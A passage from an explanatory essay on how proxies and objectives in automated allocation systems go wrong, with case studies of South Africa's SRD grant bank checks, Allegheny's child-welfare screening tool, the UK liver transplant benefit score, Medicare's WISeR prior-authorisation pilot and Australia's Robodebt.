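At first, officials checked applicants against government databases, many of which were out of date. Tax records could lag by 18 months. Brenton van Vrede, a manager at Sassa, the agency that runs the grant, admitted that "a lot of people got excluded that should not have been excluded". *Digital Profiteers (Part One)* (May, 2026) describes how Sassa then turned to the banks. Every month a program adds up the previous month's deposits into a person's account, and the bank tells Sassa if the total is above R624. Van Vrede considered the chance of error small,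 since the program only has to add. The totals are probably right, just as the American tool was right about cost, but deposits are not the same as income.

Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, told the court that she lost the grant in January 2023 after receiving R1,000 towards her own mother's burial. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), Mark Gaffley gives temporary loans and money received on someone else's behalf as other examples of deposits that can be mistaken for income. The test can also count money twice when relatives transfer it to each other. If a woman receives R700 and passes all of it to her adult son, both accounts show deposits of more than R624, so both people fail the test although they have only R700 between them. Cash wages may never reach an account, so the test can also approve people who earn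 too much.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled in their favour. Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. "Financial support" means other regular money to which the person has a legal right, so a one-off gift counts as neither. The judge declared the bank and database checks unconstitutional, along with the online-only application process, the R624 threshold and the size of the grant. The court ordered the government to draw up a plan to raise the threshold and the grant, but did not set the amounts.

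The Treasury had argued that no other method could establish people's income as reliably, and that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud. Twala accepted that safeguards were needed but rejected this one. The Treasury also said that the people who pass the bank test are clearly the neediest. That may be broadly true, but the test also excludes equally poor people who have received a loan or money for a funeral.

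The government estimated that a narrower definition of income could raise the grant's cost by as much as R60 billion a year. Twala called the estimate speculative and found that the government persisted with the bank checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The proxy failed to serve the grant's legal purpose, but if Twala was right about the motive, it did what the government wanted, much as the Mount St. Mary's survey served the university's president.

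The number of people the bank checks wrongly exclude is hard to estimate. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new rules let the bank checks override the databases. But those rules also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350, so the bank checks don't explain the whole fall. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports a claim by the applicants' lawyer that up to 33% of applicants may be wrongly excluded, but that figure concerns errors in the databases. The lawyer also said that officials refuse 99% of about a million appeals a month. This refusal rate does not establish that the first decisions were mostly correct, because the regulations barred people from submitting new evidence on appeal, which left someone like Sibya no way to explain a deposit.

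The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. Judgment was still pending on 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The appeal suspends the High Court's orders in the meantime. About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028.

### Removal from home as a sign of danger

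Unlike the hospital's label, which made patients look too healthy, a biased label in child protection can make disadvantaged families look too risky. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, the tool gives a score from 1 to 20 to hotline staff, who decide whether to investigate. The county wants to find children in danger, but serious abuse is rare and often hidden, so the model instead predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years.

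Removal depends on both how much danger a child is in and how likely the authorities are to notice and act. Suppose the children in two homes face the same 10% chance of serious harm. If officials would detect the harm and remove the child in 80% of such cases in a closely watched neighbourhood but in only 40% elsewhere, the recorded risks are 8% and 4%. Virginia Eubanks makes a similar objection to the tool in *Automating Inequality* (2018), because poor families rely on public services that keep records on them, while richer families can pay for private help that doesn't appear in the county's data. Poor families may therefore face needless investigations, and the tool may miss endangered children in richer families.

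The tool's defenders reply that removal is a better label than, say, another call to the hotline, because it is a serious step that a court has to review. They also have evidence from outside the child-protection system. *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan et al., 2020) found that children with high scores had considerably higher rates of hospital treatment for injuries. So the score picks up real danger as well as the habits of officials. It is still unclear whether poor and better-off children with the same score face the same danger, the comparison that exposed the flaw in the health-care algorithm.

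The tool's defence also rests on what happened once staff had the scores. In an evaluation for the county, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) found that the tool modestly improved the identification of children who needed further help. The gap between the rates at which the county opened cases for Black and White children also narrowed. Staff may deserve some of the credit. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that following the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and White children investigated, compared with 9 points when staff made the decisions. The hotline staff seem to have corrected their tool far more than the hospital's doctors corrected theirs.

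### Why more data may not help

Collecting more data on the disadvantaged group, which is often the response to a biased model, can help if the model has too few examples. If the labels are wrong, though, extra records with the same error mostly reinforce that error. Suppose the records show a need for care in 80 out of 100 seriously ill patients from one group, but in only 60 out of 100 equally ill patients from another. A model trained on the first group alone scores everyone this ill at about 80%. If it is also trained on plenty of records from the second group, and can tell the groups apart, it learns to score the second group at 60%. Increasing those records from a thousand to a million reduces the random error around the 60% but leaves the 20-point gap between the groups.

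In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training data, but not the test data, in seven standard datasets, which gave them eight comparisons between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. For each group, they measured the share of people with a positive label whom the model correctly identified, then took the difference between the groups. Removing everyone in the disadvantaged group from the training data significantly widened this gap in only two of the eight comparisons.

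Wrong labels usually did much more damage than leaving a group out of the training data. In one set of chest scans, leaving women out widened the gap between women and men from 1 to 6 percentage points. Keeping women in but relabelling 20% of their positive cases as negative widened it to 9 points, and relabelling all their positive cases widened it to 48.

Ceccon and colleagues then combined the two problems. When they flipped 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, leaving the group out produced a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons than including it did. They conclude that omitting the group may be preferable, but the evidence is weak. Five of the six improvements were within one standard deviation of zero. In the sixth, which compared married and unmarried people, leaving out the unmarried narrowed the gap by 13 points, but it had already narrowed it by 7 points with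 the original labels. It is safer to conclude that extra records with biased labels may bring little benefit and can sometimes do harm.

The damage also depended on how accurately a model could predict group membership. A model could tell women's scans from men's almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998. In datasets on reoffending and employment, where the AUC for race was below 0.7, even flipping every positive label did not significantly change the gap. But the wrong labels in those datasets also made the model miss more qualifying people in the advantaged group, so the unchanged gap does not show that the labels were harmless. The pattern fits the example of Dora and Ewa, in which the model could give Ewa a lower score only because its inputs revealed her poor access. In the health-care case, more claims from Black patients would probably have given the tool a more precise estimate of how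 little hospitals spend on them.

### How a proxy can lower the need on record

Suppose Dora's place on the programme brings her extra appointments, which raise her access from 90% to 95%. Ewa, after another year without help, gives up on a specialist with a long waiting list, and her access falls from 60% to 55%. Both still need €10,000 of care, but Dora's recorded spending is now €9,500 and Ewa's is €5,500. The gap has grown from €3,000 to €4,000, and the next score will count it as a difference in need.

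The programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have produced such a loop, since each year's score used the previous year's claims and such programmes tend to increase spending on primary care. They did not measure whether this happened, and the opposite is also possible. If the programme keeps Dora out of hospital, her spending may fall, while Ewa's untreated illness may eventually put her in an emergency ward and raise hers. The spending record would then reflect their needs more accurately, but only after Ewa had come to harm.

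In South Africa, the feedback loop operated through the grant's budget. In March 2023, 14 million people applied for the grant and the government approved only 8.3 million. According to Twala, this led the Treasury to cut the grant's budget from R44 billion to R36 billion. The next year's budget was R33.6 billion, enough for about 8 million people, although the government itself estimated that 18.3 million had incomes below the threshold. The Treasury pointed out that the money had never run out. Twala answered that it had lasted only because the rules kept eligible people from getting the grant.

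## Maximising total benefit across a population

Even if an agency could measure exactly how much each person would gain from a service, it would still have to decide how to combine the gains. A plain total is the same whether the gains go to people who have plenty or to people who have almost nothing. If good health or a quiet home helps people get more out of the service, an agency that maximises the total will steer it towards people who already have those advantages.

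### Three ways of adding up

A social welfare function is a formula that turns everyone's level of well-being into a single number for the whole population. Write hᵢ for the level that person i reaches after the allocation. The utilitarian function adds up the levels:

W = Σᵢ hᵢ

Priority to the worst-off, also called maximin, counts only the lowest level:

W = minᵢ hᵢ

Between the two are functions that first pass each level through a concave curve g, which flattens as h rises, so that each extra point adds less:

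W = Σᵢ g(hᵢ), for example with g(h) = √h

Economists often use g(h) = h^(1−ε) ÷ (1 − ε), or log h when ε = 1. Setting ε to 0 gives the plain sum, 0.5 gives the same ranking as the square root, and very large values come close to maximin. A concave curve produces welfare weights automatically. With the square root, an extra point for someone at level 25 counts twice as much as one for someone at level 100.

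Suppose a clinic has 20 hours of therapy to divide between two patients. Marta starts at 30 on a mobility scale and Nils at 20. Each hour raises Marta's score by 3 points or Nils's by 2, perhaps because she has room at home to practise. If Nils gets x hours and Marta gets the rest, he ends at 20 + 2x and she ends at 90 − 3x.

| Rule | Hours for Marta | Hours for Nils | Marta's level | Nils's level | Total |
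|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 0 | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Sum of square roots | 14 | 6 | 72 | 32 | 104 |
| Worst-off first | 6 | 14 | 48 | 48 | 96 |

Under the plain sum, Marta gets every hour because each hour adds 3 for her and 2 for Nils. Maximin gives Nils hours until the two are level. If x is the number of hours he gets, this happens when 20 + 2x = 90 − 3x, so x = 14. Under the square-root rule, the last hour must add the same welfare whoever gets it, so 3 ÷ √(90 − 3x) = 2 ÷ √(20 + 2x), which gives x = 6.

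Maximising the sum gives Nils no hours, even though he starts lower and would benefit from every hour. The problem with maximin is that it would give him all 20 hours even if each hour raised his level by only a tenth of a point. He would gain 2 points, while Marta would miss out on 60. In that case, the square-root rule would give Marta all the hours.

### The UK's liver score

Liver transplants force this choice on a health service, because a liver that goes to one patient can't go to another. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, counts 781 people on the UK waiting list in its *Liver Transplantation Report* for 2024/25. In March 2018 it began ranking most adult patients nationally for livers from donors who had died from loss of brain function. Before that, livers went to transplant centres by region, and the centres chose patients by need. Its *National Liver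 Offering Scheme* gives the aims of the change as more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

*The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a review, describes a UK simulation that compared ranking patients by need, by utility (in transplant medicine, how well patients do with the organ) and by transplant benefit (the years of life gained). Ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the most years of life across the whole population.

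The resulting Transplant Benefit Score, as NHS Blood and Transplant's 2021 methods paper defines it, is a patient's predicted survival with the liver on offer minus predicted survival without a transplant, both counted over five years:

TBS = (expected days alive in the next five years with this liver) − (expected days alive in the next five years on the list)

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. This appears to be a utilitarian rule, and you would expect it to favour the young, who have the most years to gain.

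A 2024 modelling study found the opposite. It calculated scores using synthetic data and data from 1,808 patients from the Edinburgh transplant unit who were ill enough for the UK list. UKELD, in the first row below, measures how severe a patient's liver disease is, based on blood tests.

| Median | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Disease severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
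| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Benefit score | 1,317 days | 706 days |

The older patients' predicted benefit was nearly twice as large, although the two groups were equally ill by this measure. Almost all of the difference comes from the second row. Some older patients with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, could score high enough to make an offer likely, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The American and Eurotransplant systems did not prioritise by age in this way.

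### What a five-year count leaves out

Predicted survival with a transplant is almost the same for both groups because nobody can score more than five years, or about 1,826 days. If T₁ is how long a patient would live with a transplant, T₀ how long without one and H the horizon, the counted benefit is

min(T₁, H) − min(T₀, H)

Filip and Greta are two invented patients. Filip is 65 and would live 1 year without a transplant and 12 with one. Greta is 30 and would live 3 years without a transplant and 35 with one.

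| Horizon | Filip's counted gain | Greta's counted gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 10 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| 15 years | 11 years | 12 years |
| No limit | 11 years | 32 years |

The five-year count leaves out 7 of Filip's years and 30 of Greta's, and ranks him first. With a ten-year horizon he would still be two years ahead, and she overtakes him only when the horizon passes 14 years. In a study of how clinical characteristics affect the benefit of a transplant, average life expectancy afterwards was about 9 to 11 years, depending on how ill the patients were. A five-year limit therefore ignores around half of an average recipient's remaining life.

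In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues also point out that predicted survival with a transplant hardly affects the ranking. About 85% of recipients survive five years, so the prediction is high for nearly everyone. The benefit score therefore mostly measures how soon people would die without a liver, which makes it behave much like a need score.

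So the young lose out because the score uses a shortened version of the utilitarian sum. A sum over whole lifetimes would put Greta far ahead. Whether the score also neglects the worst-off depends on how you define them. Filip has less time left, but without a liver he would die at 66 and Greta at 33. Maximin favours Filip if the measure is remaining life and Greta if it is the length of a whole life.

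### The case for the scheme

Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years. Survival from joining the list improved, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. The Edinburgh study found that the scheme evened out death rates across age groups. Seven patient organisations want the score changed, but they accept in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), that fewer people have died waiting.

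Later figures are mostly consistent with this. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 10–11% of patients who joined the list in the three years to March 2017 died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Since the scheme began, the yearly figure has stayed below 10%, except among patients listed in the first year of the pandemic, for whom it reached 12%. This is despite a fall in the share who got a transplant within a year, from 65–71% before the scheme to around 60% from 2020 onwards. More patients also wait longer than a year. About a quarter of those listed since March 2021 were still on the list after a year, compared with 14–19% before the scheme.

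The score's contribution to the improvement is harder to measure because the UK introduced national matching at the same time, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that part of the gain may come from national matching, which sent livers to previously underserved regions.

The designers chose five years because they had no data for longer periods. This is a reasonable defence, since a forecast of Greta's survival in 2055 would be largely guesswork. But the five-year count already goes beyond some of the data. Most patients get a transplant, die or leave the list within two years, so the methods paper had little evidence on how long people survive without a transplant after that. In the updated score, the designers filled this gap with estimates based on published studies. The effect on younger patients was also foreseeable. Narayanan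 and colleagues quote a patient group that warned in 2015 that a five-year limit would underestimate what younger patients gain.

NHS Blood and Transplant also rejects the claim that nobody under 40 can get a liver through the score. In a reply that Narayanan and colleagues print, it says that 133 people aged 17 to 39 did so over three financial years, and that another 285 got livers by other routes, such as from donors whose hearts had stopped, whose livers each centre still allocates itself. These figures refute that claim, but they don't show whether younger patients have as good a chance as equally ill older ones. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites a BBC report that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than people over 60.

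Doctors can turn down a liver for one patient but can't use that decision to move another patient up the ranking. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms* leaves the final decision to the transplant centre, but if the centre declines an offer, the liver goes to the next person in the ranking.

### Revising the score

Another fault in the first version was that it predicted a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without cancer, so people with cancer rarely got livers through the score. Before changing it, the designers replayed the allocation of 559 donors' livers among 1,194 patients under 14 versions of the model. NHS Blood and Transplant's 2021 simulation results show that the designers did not simply pick the version with the most years of life.

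The version with the highest estimate, 4,131 patient-years, put cancer patients first for only 3% of donors, although they made up 21% of the list. The designers recommended a version that put them first for 15% of donors, with an estimate of 3,886 patient-years, 6% lower. They did so partly because they thought the other version treated cancer patients unfairly and partly because they distrusted its survival estimates.

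In the simulation of the recommended version, 39% of patients aged 17 to 29 got a liver, compared with 51% in reality that year. Among patients in their sixties, the share rose from 55% to 63%. The designers noticed this and attributed it to the higher average age of cancer patients. They had decided to protect cancer patients' share of livers even though this somewhat reduced the total years of life gained, and they accepted the effect on younger patients as a consequence. The updated score came into use in October 2022.

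Patient groups also object that the score counts days alive without asking what those days are like. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors usually diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. One patient in the joint statement waited more than three years and by the second was too ill to work. A quality weight q between 0 and 1 would change the benefit to

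q₁T₁ − q₀T₀

A miserable life on the waiting list makes q₀ small, which raises the benefit. A lasting disability that a transplant can't cure lowers both q₀ and q₁. If it cuts both weights by a third, it cuts the counted benefit by a third, so a disabled patient drops down the ranking. Narayanan and colleagues warn about this side-effect of quality-adjusted life years, which health economists use widely. A system could count suffering on the list without discounting life after the transplant, but that is a choice about whose gains should count, which can't be decided from survival data.

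The whole scheme was reviewed in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft report that September, describes recommendations for an appeals process, an end to using age as an unadjusted variable, and a score based on need that would include quality of life. The charity supports these but complains that changes agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and moving into implementation. Basing the score on need would not automatically help younger patients, since the present score already depends mostly on need. The effect will depend on how the new score measures need and who sets the weights.

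### Austria's job prospects

In the liver scheme, a poor outlook without help raises a patient's priority. The Austrian employment service planned to reserve its most expensive programmes for people with middling job prospects, so a poor outlook would lower a person's priority for them. The published version of its model is a logistic regression, which adds up points for a person's characteristics and converts the total into a probability. Allhutter and colleagues found that, besides the 0.14 for being a woman, the model deducted 0.15 for care duties, but only for women, and 0.67 for a health impairment.

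For someone who would otherwise have a 50% chance of finding work, these deductions lower the predicted chance as follows.

| Characteristics | Predicted chance |
|---|---|
| None of these | 50% |
| Woman | 47% |
| Woman with care duties | 43% |
| Person with a health impairment | 34% |
| Woman with care duties and a health impairment | 28% |

A lower score could bring more help to someone who dropped from the high group to the middle group, but less to someone who dropped from the middle group to the low group. People with several deductions are at risk of the second drop, and they may also have the fewest other ways back into work.

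The agency's defence that the model reflected a harsh labour market could equally well justify giving these groups more help. Efficiency was a better argument, but in the results from Eppel and colleagues, the low group gained more per participant than the middle group from temporary jobs and open-market courses. For those programmes, maximising total benefit and giving priority to the worst-off both favour the low group. The two principles conflict only for training that the agency bought from outside providers, which helped the middle group about twice as much. For that training, the low group should come first only if a job for one of its members counts about twice as much as a job for someone in the middle group. The court that ruled in the agency's favour in 2025 did not have to consider this, because the case was about data protection.

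### Choosing the programme as well as the ranking

So far the budget, the data and the number of places have been fixed. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, treat these as choices too. They write the best welfare that a programme can achieve as

V*(D, u, α) = max over π of E[u(y, π(x))], subject to E[π(x)] ≤ α

Here D describes the population and the data available about it, α is the share of people the programme can serve, and u is the utility function. The rule π uses a person's data x to decide whether they get help, and y is the outcome that matters, such as time out of work. Each affordable combination of D, u and α has a value of V*. These values form what the paper calls a welfare surface, and the planner looks for its highest point.

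In one example, u is 1 if a person who gets help is among the worst-off, such as jobseekers at high risk of long-term unemployment, and 0 otherwise. With that utility function, the same Austrian forecasts would have led to the places going to the people with the worst prospects. One weakness of this function is that it counts how many of the worst-off get help, not how much the help benefits them.

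The choice of u, the measure of welfare, also affects how much a planner should be willing to spend on finding out who is poor. Suppose a town has €2,000 a month to give to 100 households. Twenty of them live on €100 a month and eighty on €400, but the town doesn't know which are which. It can give every household €20, or pay for a survey and divide what is left among the poorest twenty.

| Welfare measure | Most the survey is worth per month |
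|---|---|
| Total income | €0 |
| Sum of square roots of income | €656 |
| Income of the poorest household | €1,600 |

If the measure is total income, a euro counts the same whichever household receives it, so any money spent on the survey is wasted. Under the square-root measure, giving every household €20 raises the sum by 58.6. Giving money only to the poorest twenty households achieves the same rise with €1,344, which leaves €656 for the survey. Under maximin, spending up to €1,600 on the survey would be justified, because the remaining €400 still gives each of the poorest twenty €20. At that price, the poorest are no better off than under equal payments, and the other eighty households each lose €20, which maximin does not count.

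Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues derive a general test for whether a planner has divided a programme's budget well. In the best design, the last euro spent on each adjustable part of the programme, such as better data or more places, adds the same amount of welfare. If one part adds more than another, the planner should move money to it. In an earlier theoretical model that they build on, adding places is worth far more than improving predictions when a programme serves only a small share of people.

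Between March 2018 and September 2025, surgeons transplanted about 80% of the livers offered from donors after brain death but only about 25% of the 6,691 offered from donors whose hearts had stopped. Many of the rest were unsuitable, but raising that 25% to 35% would have meant roughly 90 more transplants a year without denying a liver to another patient.

Whether it is better to invest in more places or better data depends on the programme. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite research on Wisconsin schools that found early-warning systems can deliver much of their value without predicting each pupil's risk. They also cite a study of eviction prevention in which targeting individuals worked much better than targeting whole neighbourhoods.

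## Leaving out the cost of wrongly refusing or charging people

Agencies that pay benefits or insure patients also have to refuse claims and recover money they should not have paid. They can mistakenly pay a claim that breaks the rules or refuse one that meets them. An objective based on the agency's accounts includes the money lost to wrong payments but can leave out wrong refusals entirely, because those mostly harm the claimant.

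### How sure an agency should be

Let q be the probability that a claim is invalid, M the cost of paying an invalid claim and W the cost of refusing a valid one. Paying has an expected cost of qM, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − q)W. Refusing is therefore the better choice when

qM > (1 − q)W, or equivalently q > W ÷ (W + M)

If an agency gives wrongly refusing a valid claim nine times the weight of paying an invalid one, it should refuse only when it is more than 90% sure that the claim is invalid. If it weights the two errors equally, the threshold is 50%. If it gives wrongful refusals no weight, any doubt is enough to refuse. If 1,000 claims each have a 20% chance of being invalid, an agency using either of the first two thresholds pays them all. An agency that gives wrongful refusals no weight refuses them all, including about 800 valid ones, even though its probabilities are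 exactly right.

Agencies can usually check a claim before deciding. Suppose a check costs 0.3 on the same scale and always reveals the truth. It is worth doing when 0.3 is less than both qM and (1 − q)W. With M = 1, this gives:

| Cost of a wrongful refusal (W) | If no check is possible, refuse when the chance of invalidity is above | If a check is possible, check when the chance is between | If a check is possible, refuse without one when the chance is above |
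|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 30% and 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% and 70% | 70% |
| 0 | 0% | Never | 0% |

An agency that sets W to 0 has no reason to check anything, because it counts no loss from refusing, so nothing it could learn would make paying the better choice.

Wrongly refusing people usually harms them more if they are poorer, so refusing poorer people should take stronger evidence. Wrongly approving a claim can also do more than waste money, since an unnecessary operation may injure the patient. A low threshold for refusal therefore doesn't always mean that an agency has ignored claimants.

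### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 or over and people with disabilities. Under traditional Medicare, doctors have rarely needed permission before treating a patient. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, started a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or misuse, including steroid injections in the spine and electrical nerve stimulators. In each state, one private company uses AI to help review doctors' requests for permission. If a doctor treats the patient without asking first, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

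CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out how the companies earn their money. For each refusal that stands, CMS pays

benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends when a patient in that area receives the service. The discount removes savings that Medicare's ordinary reviews were already making. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's score on measures such as accuracy and speed. For a service with a benchmark of $4,000 and a discount of 10%, a company with full marks for quality earns $900 by refusing the service and nothing by approving it. By contrast, the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, as Hanson points out in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*.

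The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for the programme's records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) summarises about 1,000 pages of them. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix Health, which covers Washington, refused more than it approved. CMS expects answers within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. According to letters that CMS released later, 459 cases in New Jersey were still waiting for a decision letter on 6 February, and by late February CMS had learned that Arizona's contractor had sent no decision letters.

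The totals don't show how many refusals were wrong. CMS chose these services because it suspected that doctors were overusing them. You would expect many refusals if CMS was right, but also if the companies were refusing care to earn higher fees. Some of the early problems had nothing to do with fees. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready, even though its contract rewards refusals.

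Delays can hurt patients even when treatment is eventually approved. Hanson cites an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who has an injection for back pain every quarter at a clinic two and a half hours from his home. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to come back about a month later. The formula for the contractor's fee does not account for this travel.

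### The government's case for the pilot

CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* argues that unnecessary procedures expose patients to pain, bleeding and infection, and that some providers have abused Medicare by selling expensive treatments to people who would not benefit. The pilot leaves the coverage rules unchanged. It excludes emergency care and anything dangerous to delay.

There are good reasons to suspect waste. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* reports that spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use on chronic wounds, ranged from $143 per person in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma. Differences in the severity of patients' wounds seem unlikely to explain a nearly fivefold gap.

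According to CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), an earlier scheme requiring advance approval for regular non-emergency ambulance journeys did not harm access to care or its quality, and such schemes have greatly reduced spending on the services they target. But regional contractors made the decisions in those schemes, so we can learn little from them about what happens when the reviewer earns a share of the savings. Researchers at the USC Schaeffer Center, a health-policy institute in California, say that the limited evidence so far links AI-aided review to more refusals and larger cuts in care than review without AI.

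CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the safeguards. A licensed clinician has to review every refusal, and CMS audits the decisions. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician. The company pays for handling resubmissions, and it loses its fee if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. CMS can also withhold payments or expel a company for poor performance.

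### Why losing the fee is a weak deterrent

Taking back the fee leaves the company with nothing for that case, as if it had approved the request at the start. If the refusal stands, the company keeps the $900. On this part of the contract alone, a wrongful refusal can earn the company money but cannot cost it any, so W in the threshold formula is below zero for the company.

The size of the gain depends on how often patients and doctors challenge wrongful refusals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* found that patients and doctors appealed 6.4% of refused requests in traditional Medicare in 2022, before WISeR. In Medicare Advantage, the version that private insurers run, they appealed 11.5% in 2024, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. If a is the chance that someone challenges a wrongful refusal and gets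 it overturned, the company expects to keep (1 − a) × $900. A fine of $900 × (1 − a) ÷ a for each overturned refusal would cancel the expected gain.

| Wrongful refusals challenged | Expected fee if 80.7% of challenges succeed | Fine per overturned refusal that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $174 | about $220 |
| 50% | $537 | about $1,330 |
| 11.5% | $816 | about $8,800 |
| 6.4% | $854 | about $16,500 |

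These figures are illustrative. They combine data from two programmes and leave out the cost of clinicians and resubmissions. People probably challenge wrongful refusals more often than justified ones, and resubmitting a request is easier than appealing, so the true value of *a* may be well above the bottom row. The success rate also varies. Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands* gives 67% for Medicare Advantage in 2025. Neither success rate shows that most refusals are wrong, because the people who appeal are likely to have the strongest cases.

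The quality multiplier doesn't change the incentive much. A company that falls from the top band to the bottom loses 10% of its fees, which it can recover by refusing 11% more requests. Expulsion is a more serious threat, but only if the audits find the errors.

Appealing can also be risky for the patient. A doctor can't appeal against the refusal of an advance request. According to one contractor's guidance, Cohere Health's *Medicare Novitas What happens after submission*, the doctor has to provide the treatment, submit the claim and have it denied before appealing. CMS requires the doctor to warn the patient beforehand that Medicare may not pay. A patient with savings can take that chance, but a patient without them may go without the treatment. In that case there is no claim to appeal, and the company keeps its fee.

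CMS plans to excuse doctors from review if the company reviewing their requests approves at least 90% of them, although companies may set a lower threshold. This should spare careful doctors a lot of paperwork. But a company earns nothing from a doctor it has excused, so it has a reason to keep approval rates below the threshold. There is no public evidence that any company has done this.

WISeR was still running in early December 2026. In May the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the notice creating the pilot was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress. A House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot in June, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. Hanson notes that the temporary spending law that keeps WISeR going expires on 11 December, which gives its opponents another chance. CMS intends the pilot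 to last until the end of 2031 and may add more services. A planning document among the released records mentions cancer treatment and air ambulances.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayment of benefits that people had already received. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income that recipients had reported each fortnight with the yearly earnings that employers had reported to the tax office. Officials had made such comparisons for years, but they had normally investigated a mismatch, for instance by asking the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, software spread the yearly total evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt, which the recipient had to disprove. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

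Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so an average was reliable only for people whose earnings hardly varied. Suppose Mia earns A$2,600 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims unemployment benefit for the other half, reporting her income correctly throughout. At the time, a single adult received roughly A$530 a fortnight and lost the whole benefit once their fortnightly income was a little above A$1,000.

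| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,600 | A$0 | A$33,800 in total |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,300 | A$1,300 | A$33,800 in total |
| Benefit she received per fortnight | A$0 | A$530 | A$6,890 in total |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | A$0 | A$0 | A$0 |

On the averaged figures, Mia was never poor enough to qualify, so she owes all A$6,890, or A$7,579 with the 10% recovery fee that the government added to many debts. In fact, she owes nothing. Averaging could also work in a recipient's favour. Someone who earned A$200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next would average A$100, about the amount people could earn before their benefit fell. But the largest false debts went to people who moved in and out of work, such as casual workers and students with summer jobs.

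The software never estimated how likely it was that a debt was real. It treated a mismatch as sufficient evidence unless the recipient could produce payslips, sometimes from years earlier. An agency that set W close to zero would behave this way. The government counted the money it recovered as savings, while other people lost time, worried and paid debts they did not owe. Dropping the calls to employers made sense under the same accounting because the calls cost money and mostly protected recipients.

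Appeals did little to stop the scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled several times that income averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings to the next level, where decisions were public, and kept averaging other people's incomes. It gave up the practice only in November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was not valid.

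Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a class action settlement in June 2021, said the government had unlawfully raised at least A$1.76 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It agreed to refund this money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation, which is less than A$300 for each person who had paid.

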